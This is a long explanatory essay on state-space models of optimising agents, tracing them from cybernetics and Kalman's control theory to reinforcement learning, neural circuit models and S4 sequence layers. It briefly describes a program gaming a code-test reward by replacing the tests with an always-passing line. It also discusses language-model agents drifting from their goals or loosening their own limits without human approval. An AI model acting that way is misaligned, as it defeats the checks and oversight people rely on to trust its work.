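# The state-space model of optimising agents, from cybernetics to machine learning and theoretical neuroscience

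## What a state-space model of an agent is

A state-space model is a pair of equations that describes how a system behaves over time. One equation gives the system's next state from its present state and whatever acts on it. The other gives what an observer can measure. Engineers use such models to design autopilots, missile guidance and factory processes, and the field that studies them is control theory. Since the 1980s, researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have used much the same equations to describe agents, meaning programs, animals or people that act on their surroundings to bring something about.

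### The parts and the two equations

The plant is the system that somebody wants to control, such as a room, an aircraft, a vat of bacteria or an arm. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, is enough to predict its future behaviour. The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave this idea an exact form in 1960. A cart on a track needs two numbers, position and velocity, because position alone does not determine where the cart will be a second later. An action is an input that influences the plant, such as a push on the cart. An observation is what the sensors measure, which may be less than the whole state. For example, a single reading from a ruler beside the track gives the cart's position but not its velocity.

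In symbols:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

At time step t, x(t) is the state, u(t) is the action and y(t) is the observation. The function f describes the plant's dynamics by mapping the current state and action to the next state. The function g maps a state to an observation. If the dynamics are random, f gives probabilities for the possible next states instead of a single next state. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* gives the linear version, in which f multiplies the state by one matrix (a table of numbers) and the action by another, then adds the results.

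Both equations describe the plant. An agent also needs a controller, the rule that turns states or observations into actions. If the controller's actions depend on the measured results of its earlier actions, the arrangement has feedback. The last part is optional, as the room below will show. It is a cost function c, which assigns a number to each state and action, and a controller that has one should keep the total small:

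total cost = c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + c(x(2), u(2)) + …

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses different terms for these. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the goal is to make the total large, and a policy is a controller. In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto explain that they replace the engineers' terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" with "agent", "environment" and "action" because more readers understand them.

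### A room with one number

A room with a heater and a cooler makes a very small example. Somebody has chosen a temperature for it, the set point. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above the set point, so that x = 10 means ten degrees too warm and x = −2 means two degrees too cold. Let u be the number of degrees by which the equipment warms the room in one step, with negative values for cooling. Then

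x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The thermometer is perfect, so y = x. The controller is

u(t) = −k x(t)

where k, the gain, fixes how strongly the controller reacts to a given deviation. Put the second equation into the first and the whole system shrinks to x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t). Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. Here is what follows from a start at ten degrees too warm:

| Gain k | Factor 1 − k | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) |
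|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 |

With k = 0.5, the controller removes half of the deviation at every step and the room settles smoothly. With k = 1.2, it cools a room that is ten degrees too warm by twelve degrees. The room becomes two degrees too cold, then slightly too warm, but each error is a fifth the size of the last. With k = 2.2, each correction overshoots so far that the error grows. After three steps the room is 17.3 degrees too cold, even though every correction was in the right direction.

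The limits on k follow from the factor 1 − k. Any k between 0 and 2 eventually brings the room to the set point, k = 1 does it in one step, and k = 2 leaves the error swinging between +10 and −10 forever. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics paper, gives a general version of this in words. It compares the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop with its size at the start. If the loop opposes the disturbance and the ratio is below one, the feedback regulates. At one the disturbance oscillates, and above one the oscillations grow until the system breaks or something limits them. The paper also calls this ratio "gain", but in the room example it corresponds to the size of 1 − k, not to k. Engineers and astronomers had met the problem much earlier. Bissell credits George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, with a formal analysis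 in 1840 of a device that kept a telescope on a star while the Earth turned. Airy found that such a device could become unstable.

Feedback lets a controller correct for disturbances that nobody planned for. Suppose an engineer works out in advance that cooling of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 degrees will bring x from 10 to 1.25, and programs that schedule into a cooler with no thermometer. If nothing disturbs the room, the schedule and the feedback controller with k = 0.5 give identical results. Now suppose a draught cools the room by four degrees after the first step, so that x is 1 instead of 5. The feedback controller measures 1, and the next two values are 0.5 and 0.25. The schedule still applies cooling of 2.5 and 1.25 degrees, which leaves x at −2.75, and it never corrects the four-degree error, however long it runs.

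Real rooms leak heat, and a household thermostat usually switches the heating on or off instead of scaling it. A good thermostat also turns the heater off slightly early, because the heater and sensor both lag. To capture the lag, the model would need a second number in its state, the heater's temperature.

### A set point but no cost function

Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes negative feedback as a mechanism's ability to take in the result of its own action, work out a correction from the distance between that result and a "pre-specified" goal, and act to reduce the distance. In the thermostat, a person specifies the goal. The same was true of the first independent European feedback device that Bissell lists, the furnace regulator of Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633), in which a thermometer worked a valve in the flue and a set of screws changed the temperature that the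 device would hold. The goal enters the equations for the room only through the choice to measure x from the set point, which makes x zero when the room is at the desired temperature.

The model of the room has no cost function. It assigns no penalty to being three degrees too warm for an hour or to running the cooler at full power, so it gives no reason to prefer a gain of k = 0.5 to k = 1. If we add a cost for deviation and a cost for effort, one gain becomes the best. An observer could construct a cost function that k = 0.5 minimises, but the model does not include that function and the thermostat does not compute with it.

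Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, build on this distinction. They divide control problems into regulation and tracking, in which the plant should follow a reference level or path, and optimal control, in which the controller should maximise or minimise some measure of the plant's behaviour. Engineers preferred tracking because it was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers, but someone must already know the right path. The designer of a two-legged robot may not know how each limb should move from moment to moment, but can still state the objective of going forward, staying upright and not breaking anything.

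*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1, and a flat battery, after which a person has to rescue the robot, brings −3. Unlike the thermostat, the robot has a reward and no set point. Whether it should search on a low battery depends on the probability of running flat and the size of the penalty. If the penalty were −30, going home would be better at some probabilities where searching is better with −3. The designer chooses how much each outcome is worth relative to the others, and the robot's behaviour follows from a calculation that the designer need not have done.

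### One field, then several

This formalism developed over some eighty years. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a paper that explained purpose by feedback, and in the same year Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells. The first collaboration began with war work. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow had to design a device to aim anti-aircraft guns at a plane on a curving course, and that they soon found feedback throughout the problem, both in the machinery and in the people operating the gun and the plane. Asaro notes that the predictor they built never worked very well, but the idea that one theory could cover machines and organisms survived, and by 1948 it was called cybernetics.

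The mathematics took its modern form between 1957 and 1960. Richard Bellman published dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of actions by working backwards from the end. Soon afterwards, Kalman in the United States and Lev Pontryagin in the Soviet Union published their main results on optimal control. Bissell connects the change with the Cold War. Engineers could write accurate equations for missiles, and they replaced older, approximate design methods with ones that minimised some measure of performance, such as flight time or fuel. The cost function became a standard tool in this work. Engineers could measure fuel and time, and a customer could decide how much of one to trade for the other, so nobody needed a theory of where costs come from.

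Reinforcement learning and backpropagation both emerged in the 1980s. Chris Watkins fully joined reinforcement learning to Bellman's mathematics in 1989. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, passes the error at the output back through the network to adjust each connection. Sutton and colleagues presented reinforcement learning as a computationally simple way to do optimal control without a model of the plant. The older approach estimated f from data and then computed a controller from the estimate, whereas reinforcement learning improves the controller, or a table of how good each action is, directly from experience. From the 1990s, neuroscientists applied the same ideas to perception, movement and the brain's reward signals. The language models of 2025 and 2026 also belong to this line, because their developers train them by backpropagation and then use reinforcement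 learning to raise a score on what the models produce.

Hardly any of the later work was called cybernetics. In *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections*, Marino (2020) argues that machine learning and theoretical neuroscience once overlapped within cybernetics, which treated both perception and control using feedback to reduce errors after they occur and prediction to reduce them beforehand. As those tools improved, he says, the field lost its cohesion and the new ideas developed separately in neuroscience, machine learning and control theory. The founders of artificial intelligence contributed to the split by setting up their own discipline at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. There was also a technical obstacle, because Bellman's method works backwards from the last step and it was hard to see how a learner, which experiences events in order, could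 use it.

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers resumed contact in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly over perception, but that contact later declined. Marino gives the example of predictive coding and variational autoencoders. Predictive coding is the proposal that brain circuits predict their inputs and use the errors to correct themselves. Variational autoencoders are neural networks that learn to describe data with a few hidden variables. The two share much of their mathematics, but Marino found that each community was largely unaware of the other's progress.

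His account of the model's origins is probably too simple. Bissell traces the state-space approach to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré and the Russian Aleksandr Lyapunov at the end of the nineteenth century, through Soviet research in the 1920s and 1930s that reached Western engineers only slowly. He presents cybernetics mostly as emerging alongside wartime control engineering. On that account, cybernetics contributed the concern with purpose and the ambition to treat animals and machines together, while the state equations developed separately and were combined with these ideas around 1960.

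The later fields took over the mathematics, but it is less clear which assumptions they inherited with it, especially about where goals come from and what form they take. A thermostat's goal is a position on a dial, set by a person. A missile controller's goal is to keep some quantity low, and a customer chooses the quantity. In both cases, someone outside the controller fully specifies the goal before the controller receives it.

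In reinforcement learning, the rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* therefore places a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and skeleton outside the agent. It also places the calculation of reward outside, even though in an animal this presumably happens within the body, because reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to alter it. The goal is expressed through a reward that is always a single number, although states and actions can be long lists of readings and settings.

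An engineer who builds an agent can write its reward, though this is harder than it looks. The forum post *Reward Function Design* describes a reward for computer code that gives points when the code passes its tests, and a program can collect those points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. An animal has no engineer, and in *Where does value come from?* Juechems and Summerfield list who or what designs its reward, if reward comes from outside the agent, among the open problems of reinforcement learning as a model of behaviour. They look for an answer in theories that say animals compare their current internal states with desired ones and try to close the gap, which is much closer to the thermostat than to the can-collecting robot.

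That answer also has a problem, which de Font Reaulx raised in slides from 2026 against the view that reward consists in satisfying the goals a person has acquired. People acquire new goals, and the natural explanation is that they learn them. But learning, in this formalism, requires something to optimise, which the acquired goals were supposed to provide.

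## How cybernetics defined purpose through feedback

Cybernetics began with an attempt to define what it means for a machine or an animal to have a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, offered a definition that relies only on what an outside observer can see. Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By 1943 teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to need a cause that comes later than its effect, as if the drink at the end of a reach could move the arm at the start. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to keep the idea of purpose without this backward causation.

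### Purpose as the correction of an error

They treated any object as a box and ignored what was inside. They defined output as any change the object makes in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that changes the object. Behaviour then meant any change of the object in relation to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrowed it by a series of divisions.

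"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sets aside passive behaviour, in which the object supplies none of the energy. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. All other active behaviour is random.

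Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept of purpose because they thought it described voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects the drinking, not a sequence of muscle contractions. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain moves the muscles without setting off a purpose, and they argued that this was why physiology had failed to explain voluntary movement.

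"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argued that only some machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to behave without purpose. They build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement does not lead towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. The paper counted a torpedo that steers itself to its target as purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

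What makes the torpedo different is negative feedback. With r for the goal and x for the state, this is the room's controller again:

u(t) = −k (x(t) − r)

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. The error is available before the action it controls, so no effect precedes its cause.

A snake's strike at a frog is so fast that a nerve impulse probably could not get from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to alter it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the strike as purposeful but without feedback, yet also says that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the second counts a signal that arrives before the strike as feedback.

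Feedback can also stop a system from reaching its goal, as in the room with a gain of 2.2. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a machine that steers towards a moving light and swings more and more widely until it misses. Similarly, patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, seem normal at rest, but their hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. From this likeness alone, the paper conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

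"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lastly separates behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's.

Wiener and Bigelow knew this problem from their war work. Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) quotes the letter of 20 September 1940 in which Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. The anti-aircraft predictor that followed was meant to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell could reach it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). If the plane flies at 150 metres per second and the shell takes 20 seconds, the gun has to point three kilometres ahead of the plane. In Edge's *How Technology Changes Our Concept of the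 Self*, Galison says that this way of thinking made intention simply a process of goal-directed feedback.

### Ashby's limits and the homeostat

An engineer makes sure that a torpedo's feedback points the right way, but an animal has to achieve this by itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change itself for the better in this way. The standard problem in his *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may spit at the fire, sniff at it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where it is warm but not burnt, and moves when the fire flares up or dies down.

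Ashby starts with variables that an experimenter can read off dials. If the system always takes the same course from a given set of readings, however it got there, he calls it absolute, or state-determined. Suppose two pendulums swing separately behind a panel, and the dials show each one's angle and momentum, the brightness of the lighting and the time. By trying out combinations, the experimenter will find that the angle and momentum of either pendulum form such a system, as do all four of these variables together, but that the brightness remains unpredictable.

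Ashby then treats the animal and its environment as one state-determined system. A cyclist's hands turn the handlebars, the bicycle tilts, and the balance organs in his ears respond to the tilt, which makes his hands move again. The boundary between organism and environment is partly a matter of choice. Even the bones in a sculptor's arm can count as environment for his nervous system, much as reinforcement learning researchers later treated an animal's muscles as outside the agent.

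Ashby calls a variable in this system essential if the animal's survival depends on keeping it within limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. The species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. An animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Some later theories derive an animal's reward from bodily needs of this sort. Ashby extended the idea to civilised life, where, for example, a car's roof keeps the driver dry and its carpet keeps his feet warm. The idea fits less well when people deliberately put their survival at risk, as in a hunger strike.

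To explain the kitten, he adds a second kind of change. Let p stand for the internal settings that determine how the animal reacts. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), p(t))

and p stays as it is while the essential variables are within their limits. When one of them goes outside, p jumps to another value, which need not be a better one. Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. It contains no information about which setting is right. A setting that drives an essential variable out of bounds gets replaced, and one that does not stays in place because nothing changes it.

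Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet and sends the other three units a current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The currents a unit receives push on its magnet, and a stepping switch sets the strength and direction of the push. Each switch has 25 positions, with values he took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the unit's switch steps from one position to the next until the magnet comes back.

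In one trial Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand, so that every correction pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet ran out to its limit and the switch moved to a new position, which happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre, and it returned there when he pushed it aside.

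The homeostat searches until its variables stay within a region, and does not minimise a sum of costs. Suppose one combination of settings holds the magnets within 5 degrees of the centre and another lets them swing out to 40 indefinitely. If the cost is the square of the angle, it is at most 25 per magnet at each step for the first combination and up to 1,600 for the second. Both stay inside the limits, so the homeostat keeps whichever it reaches first. As with the thermostat, an observer could write down a cost, here 0 inside the limits and 1 outside, but the machine does not compute with it. It also needs no common scale for its essential variables, which fits McCulloch's view that an organism's values may not have one.

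Blind search slows sharply as the number of units grows. If half of each unit's positions are right, and all the units must be right at once, the search takes an average of 16 trials with four units and about a million with twenty. Ashby knew that the principle was not enough by itself, and three of his chapters deal with where it fails, beginning with systems in which everything is connected to everything else. He also did not give the homeostat a model of what it regulates, although he and Conant later argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

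### A small target from many starting points

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system in a way that is close to Ashby's idea of stability. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the optimising and the thing being optimised. For example, if builders live in a sealed chamber with materials and a plan for a house, the whole chamber is an optimising system with a finished house as its target. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders will rebuild it in the morning.

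Flint also applies the definition to a program that computes the square root of 2. The program starts from a guess of z = 1 and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to reduce (z² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. If somebody overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result.

The basin in Flint's example is narrower than he says. He includes every number that the computer can represent, but with his step size of 0.001, a starting guess of −1 leads to −√2. A starting guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900, and the guesses after that grow without limit, just as the room's temperature did when the gain was too high. Starting guesses between 0 and about 15.8 reach √2. The example still fits the definition, which requires only that the basin be larger than the target.

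Other systems fail the test. Billiard balls come to rest in different places if someone nudges one of them, and a satellite stays in its new orbit after a push. Ashby had claimed that all isolated state-determined systems go towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi's page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it fails the test because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return, so the basin is no larger than the target. The homeostat passes because it recovers from many bad combinations of settings.

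The definition also allows for degrees. Robustness measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. The separation is easy for a robot that moves a vase and impossible for a tree, which Flint counts as an optimising system because it grows to full size even after somebody cuts off a branch. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target, as when an engineer alters the few memory cells that hold the vase's destination.

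Like Ashby's limits, a target set divides states into those inside and those outside, which is awkward for open-ended aims. Flint's example is a person who works to make money, for whom no bank balance is the final one. A reward function can easily handle this by giving a higher number to every higher balance. *Defining optimization* raises a different problem, which is that most definitions count any system that settles into a stable set of states as an optimiser, including very simple, unimpressive systems.

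### Four test cases

The definitions disagree about simple systems:

| System | Corrects an error (1943) | Keeps its own essential variables within limits (Ashby) | Reaches a small target from a wide basin (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, because it is passive | No, it has none | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat with its room | Yes | No, it protects the occupants' | Yes |
| Homing missile | Yes | No, it destroys itself | Yes |
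| Bacterium | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A ball in a bowl rolls back towards the bottom from either side, and in a rounded bowl the slope pushes it harder the further it is from the bottom. This has the same form as the thermostat's correction. Ashby made the point with a pendulum, whose return to the centre one may describe as goal-seeking. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball only because it supplies no energy of its own, which seems an odd test of purpose. Flint's approach is more convincing. A barrier stops the ball, whereas a robot meant to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The difference is one of degree, and the number of obstacles a system can overcome roughly measures it.

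A system can seek a goal without preserving itself. Ashby used an automatic anti-aircraft gun as an example of complex goal-seeking. A missile would also serve as an example, but it succeeds by blowing itself up, so it cannot be adaptive in Ashby's sense, which requires survival.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards food. Under the 1943 paper's classification, it would probably belong with the amoeba, as an example of feedback without prediction. But the bacterium compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. It does not measure its distance from a goal, so nothing in it corresponds directly to x − r. Changing direction at random when conditions get worse is more like what the homeostat does, although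 a tumble changes only the bacterium's heading, not how it reacts.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in it. He objected, among other things, to the word "correlation", which they had used for the relation between an object and its goal. The word is broad enough to cover a car whose driver has fainted, since the car also ends up in a definite relation to the tree it hits. Feedback rules this case out, because no signal from the tree corrected the steering.

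Taylor's more serious point was that people pursue things that do not exist. An alchemist may spend his life looking for the philosopher's stone, and no signal from the stone can correct him. One answer is that feedback can compare the current state with a stored target. A thermostat set to fifty degrees will keep a weak heater running all winter even if the room never reaches that temperature. But the goal then depends on the object's internal structure, which the 1943 method ignores.

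Rosenblueth and Wiener defended the outside view with the example of a car that pursues a man, which is quoted in *The Things We Do*, a book about feedback control and behaviour. They argued that an observer would analyse the car's behaviour in the same way whether a person or a mechanism was driving. Taylor answered that a person, at least, does not have to watch his own behaviour to find out what he intends.

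The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that serving a purpose differs from having one. On his view, a torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it. It senses and steers but needs nothing, whereas an animal moves because it is hungry or afraid. Rosenblueth and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction when they wrote that a gun may serve a purpose without being purposeful, but they counted the torpedo as purposeful because it corrects its own course. They and Jonas disagreed about whether such correction is enough for purpose, which further observation of torpedoes will not settle.

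Ashby's essential variables partly answer Jonas's objection, because an animal dies if they leave their limits. But Ashby chose the homeostat's limits of 45 degrees himself, and the machine is not harmed when a magnet moves past them. This difference matters to anyone who wants feedback to be a complete account of an animal's purposes, though not for predicting where a torpedo will go.

### Goal maintenance for language-model agents

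*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI agents on cybernetic principles. These agents are language models that use tools over thousands of steps, for example to write software. The paper describes such an agent with a state equation. The state is the context, which is the text the model currently works from, and each action and its result change this state.

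They are concerned about goal drift. As tool results and error messages accumulate, the original instruction becomes a smaller part of the context, and the agent may work on fixing the latest error instead of finishing the task. They propose two feedback loops. A fast loop keeps the goal within a permitted region by repeating the original instruction, keeping an explicit record of the current goals and replanning when the agent nears the boundary. If the agent keeps crossing the boundary, a slow loop changes the region. It may reformulate the goal, divide it into new sub-goals or ask a human overseer.

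To build this, an engineer would need to measure how far an agent's present aim is from its instructions. Blood pressure is measured in millimetres of mercury, but the meaning of a task has no comparable scale.

Wang and colleagues credit their slow loop, which can revise an agent's limits, to Ashby's ultrastability, but in *Design for a Brain* the limits stay fixed and the settings change. If an agent repeatedly failed to repair a program so that it passed all its tests, Ashby's design would have it try another method and keep the same standard, whereas the proposed slow loop could let it decide that passing most of the tests is the goal. They warn that mixing routine maintenance with goal revision can lead to uncontrolled drift, so they keep the two loops separate. Even so, an agent that may change its own limits can always meet them by loosening them, unless a person has to approve the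 change.

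## State in control theory, neural circuits and sequence models

Wang and colleagues treated the text in a language-model agent's context as its state. Judging that choice requires an exact idea of what a state is, which control engineers lacked until about 1960. Neuroscientists then used the state equation to describe circuits of neurons, and machine learning researchers turned it into a layer of some language models, where it serves a rather different purpose.

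### Why inputs and outputs were not enough

Control engineers of the 1930s and 1940s described a system by its inputs and outputs. Their main tool was the transfer function, a ratio of two polynomials used to calculate the output of a system that starts at rest. The 1943 paper on purposeful behaviour took a similar view and ignored what was inside the objects it described. Raginsky, in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, says that this stimulus-response view also influenced psychology and physiology, and that Wiener adopted it in *Cybernetics*.

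The method assumed that a system responds to an input in the same way whenever the input arrives, but a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust has a larger effect later in the flight. The method also dealt with only one input and one output at a time. Engineers who had to regulate several outputs of a chemical plant with several inputs split the problem into separate loops, with no principled reason to expect the loops to work together.

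The most dangerous failure was an instability that the output did not show. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives an example with three state variables. In convenient coordinates, and with x′ for the rate at which x changes, it is

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = −3x₂ + u

x₃′ = 2x₃ + u

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The first two variables decay when the input stops. The third grows by a factor of about 7.4 in each unit of time, so a disturbance of 0.001 reaches 22 after five units. The output y does not contain x₃, so no feedback from y can correct x₃. The factor for the growing part appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the transfer function, and engineers routinely cancelled such factors. Kalman objected that design methods based on cancellation did not control the plant any better. In an analogue computer simulation of a system with an unstable hidden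 part, electrical noise would make that part grow until the computer left its working range and stopped functioning.

### The minimal record of the past

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman wanted a theory of control as general as Claude Shannon's theory of information. He described the numbers that make up a state as "the minimal 'record' of the past history needed to predict the future behaviour". Two identical carts with the same position and velocity will respond alike to the same pushes, even if one has just rolled down a hill and the other has been coasting for a minute.

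A controller that has the state therefore needs no other information about the past. Kalman inferred this directly from the definition of state, and it is why a policy in reinforcement learning can be a rule that maps states to actions.

The definition of state allows more than one choice of numbers. The sum and difference of a cart's position and velocity predict its movement just as well as the position and velocity do. Kalman wrote in 1963 that inputs and outputs are concrete physical quantities, while the state is abstract and its coordinates are a choice.

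A system's state may require infinitely many numbers. For example, a device that plays back its input after ten seconds must hold the last ten seconds of input, and no finite list of numbers can do that exactly for an arbitrary signal. This fact later became the starting point for a kind of neural network.

### Two rooms on one dial

In Kalman's definition, a state is controllable if some input brings it to zero in a finite time, and a plant is completely controllable if every state is controllable. A plant is completely observable if measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to determine every state variable. The two properties are dual, so Kalman could turn a theorem about one into a theorem about the other.

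His example of an uncontrollable plant has two identical subsystems in parallel. Suppose that two rooms lose heat to the outdoors at the same rate. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which each room is warmer than the air outside. A single dial u heats or cools both, the second room twice as strongly as the first, and a single meter shows the sum of the two numbers. With time in hours,

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

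x₂′ = −x₂ + 2u

y = x₁ + x₂

The two heating terms cancel in the combination z = 2x₁ − x₂, which leaves z′ = −z. If the first room starts at 10 and the second at 0, z starts at 20 and falls to 7.4 after an hour, regardless of the dial setting. Both rooms can be at zero only when z is zero, and z approaches zero without ever reaching it.

The meter does not show this. Its reading follows y′ = −y + 3u, so turning the dial can bring it to exactly zero after an hour, when the first room is about 2.5 degrees too warm and the second about 2.5 degrees too cold. An engineer working from the transfer function would cancel a factor and treat the two rooms as one room with a heater three times as strong.

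Kalman also gave a test for whether a plant x′ = Ax + Bu is completely controllable, where A is a table of numbers, B is a column of numbers and there are n state variables. The plant passes if none of the columns B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B is a combination of the others. For the two rooms, B is (1, 2) and AB is (−1, −2), which is B with the sign reversed, so the plant fails. If the second room lost heat twice as fast as the first, AB would be (−1, −4). The plant would then pass, and a suitable heating schedule could bring both rooms to zero.

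In 1963 Kalman proved that one can divide any linear system into four parts, according to whether the input can steer them and whether the output reveals them. If the system starts at rest, measuring its inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is a circuit with a coil and a capacitor that, from rest, draws the same current as a plain resistor. This limits the method of 1943, in which an observer treats an animal or machine as a closed box. The observer can recover at most one of the four parts, and could miss an impending failure in the others.

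### From spiking neurons to Mamba

The Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out in the early 2000s, applies Kalman's equations to groups of neurons. Each neuron in a group fires faster or slower depending on a quantity x, and a weighted sum of all the spikes gives an estimate of x. Eliasmith and Anderson treat x as a state variable and work out what connections would make the group follow x′ = Ax + Bu.

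The difficulty is that neurons leak. A spike produces a current in the next cell that fades with a time constant τ (tau). If the connections deliver a signal A′x + B′u, the value that the group represents therefore follows

τx′ = −x + A′x + B′u

For this to match the desired equation, the connections need

A′ = τA + I

B′ = τB

where I, the identity matrix, leaves x unchanged. The added I makes up for the leak. For example, the eyes have to stay where a brief command has pointed them, which calls for x′ = u, so A is 0 and A′ is 1. The neurons must feed back exactly 100 per cent of their value. With τ at 0.1 seconds and feedback of 99 per cent, x′ would be −0.1x, and the eyes would drift back towards the centre over about ten seconds. The recipe demonstrates that spiking neurons can approximate a linear state equation. Whether a particular brain area does so is a separate question.

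The same research group built a memory for neural networks in this way, the Legendre Memory Unit, which Aaron Voelker and colleagues published in 2019. It approximates the delay that no finite state can reproduce exactly. As *Natively neuromorphic LMU architecture for encoding-free SNN-based HAR on commercial edge devices* (2024) recounts, researchers first implemented it in Nengo, the framework's simulation software. A list of numbers m summarises the input over a sliding window of θ seconds:

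θm′ = Am + Bu

Fixed formulas supply A and B. The estimate of the input a fraction r of the way back through the window is a sum of standard curves, the Legendre polynomials, weighted by the entries of m. If m has only two entries, the estimate is the straight line m₀ + m₁(2r − 1). If m₀ = 3 and m₁ = −1, the input has risen from about 2 at the start of the window to about 4 now. With more entries, the estimate can follow more complicated shapes. A nonlinear network reads this memory and affects what goes into it. According to *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021), training usually keeps A and B fixed and adjusts only the connections around the memory.

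Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, derived the same equation from an optimisation problem. They looked for the polynomial of a given size that comes closest to the input so far, and worked out how its coefficients must change as new input arrives. The solution depends on how much weight each past moment gets. Equal weight over the last θ seconds gives the Legendre Memory Unit. Equal weight over the whole past gives a new rule with no window length to choose. With a single coefficient c and inputs f, this rule is

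c(k+1) = (1 − 1/k) c(k) + (1/k) f(k)

which is the ordinary running average.

The HiPPO state must contain enough information to reconstruct the past, including parts that have no effect on the future, whereas Kalman's state needs only the information about the past that helps predict the future.

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned the equation into a network layer called S4. A, B and C, which describe a plant in control theory, become parameters that training adjusts. Their starting values matter a great deal. In an earlier model that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent.

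A computer works in steps, so S4 converts the equation into

x(k) = Āx(k−1) + B̄u(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

where the bars mark the versions for a step of a chosen size. Substituting each state into the next gives

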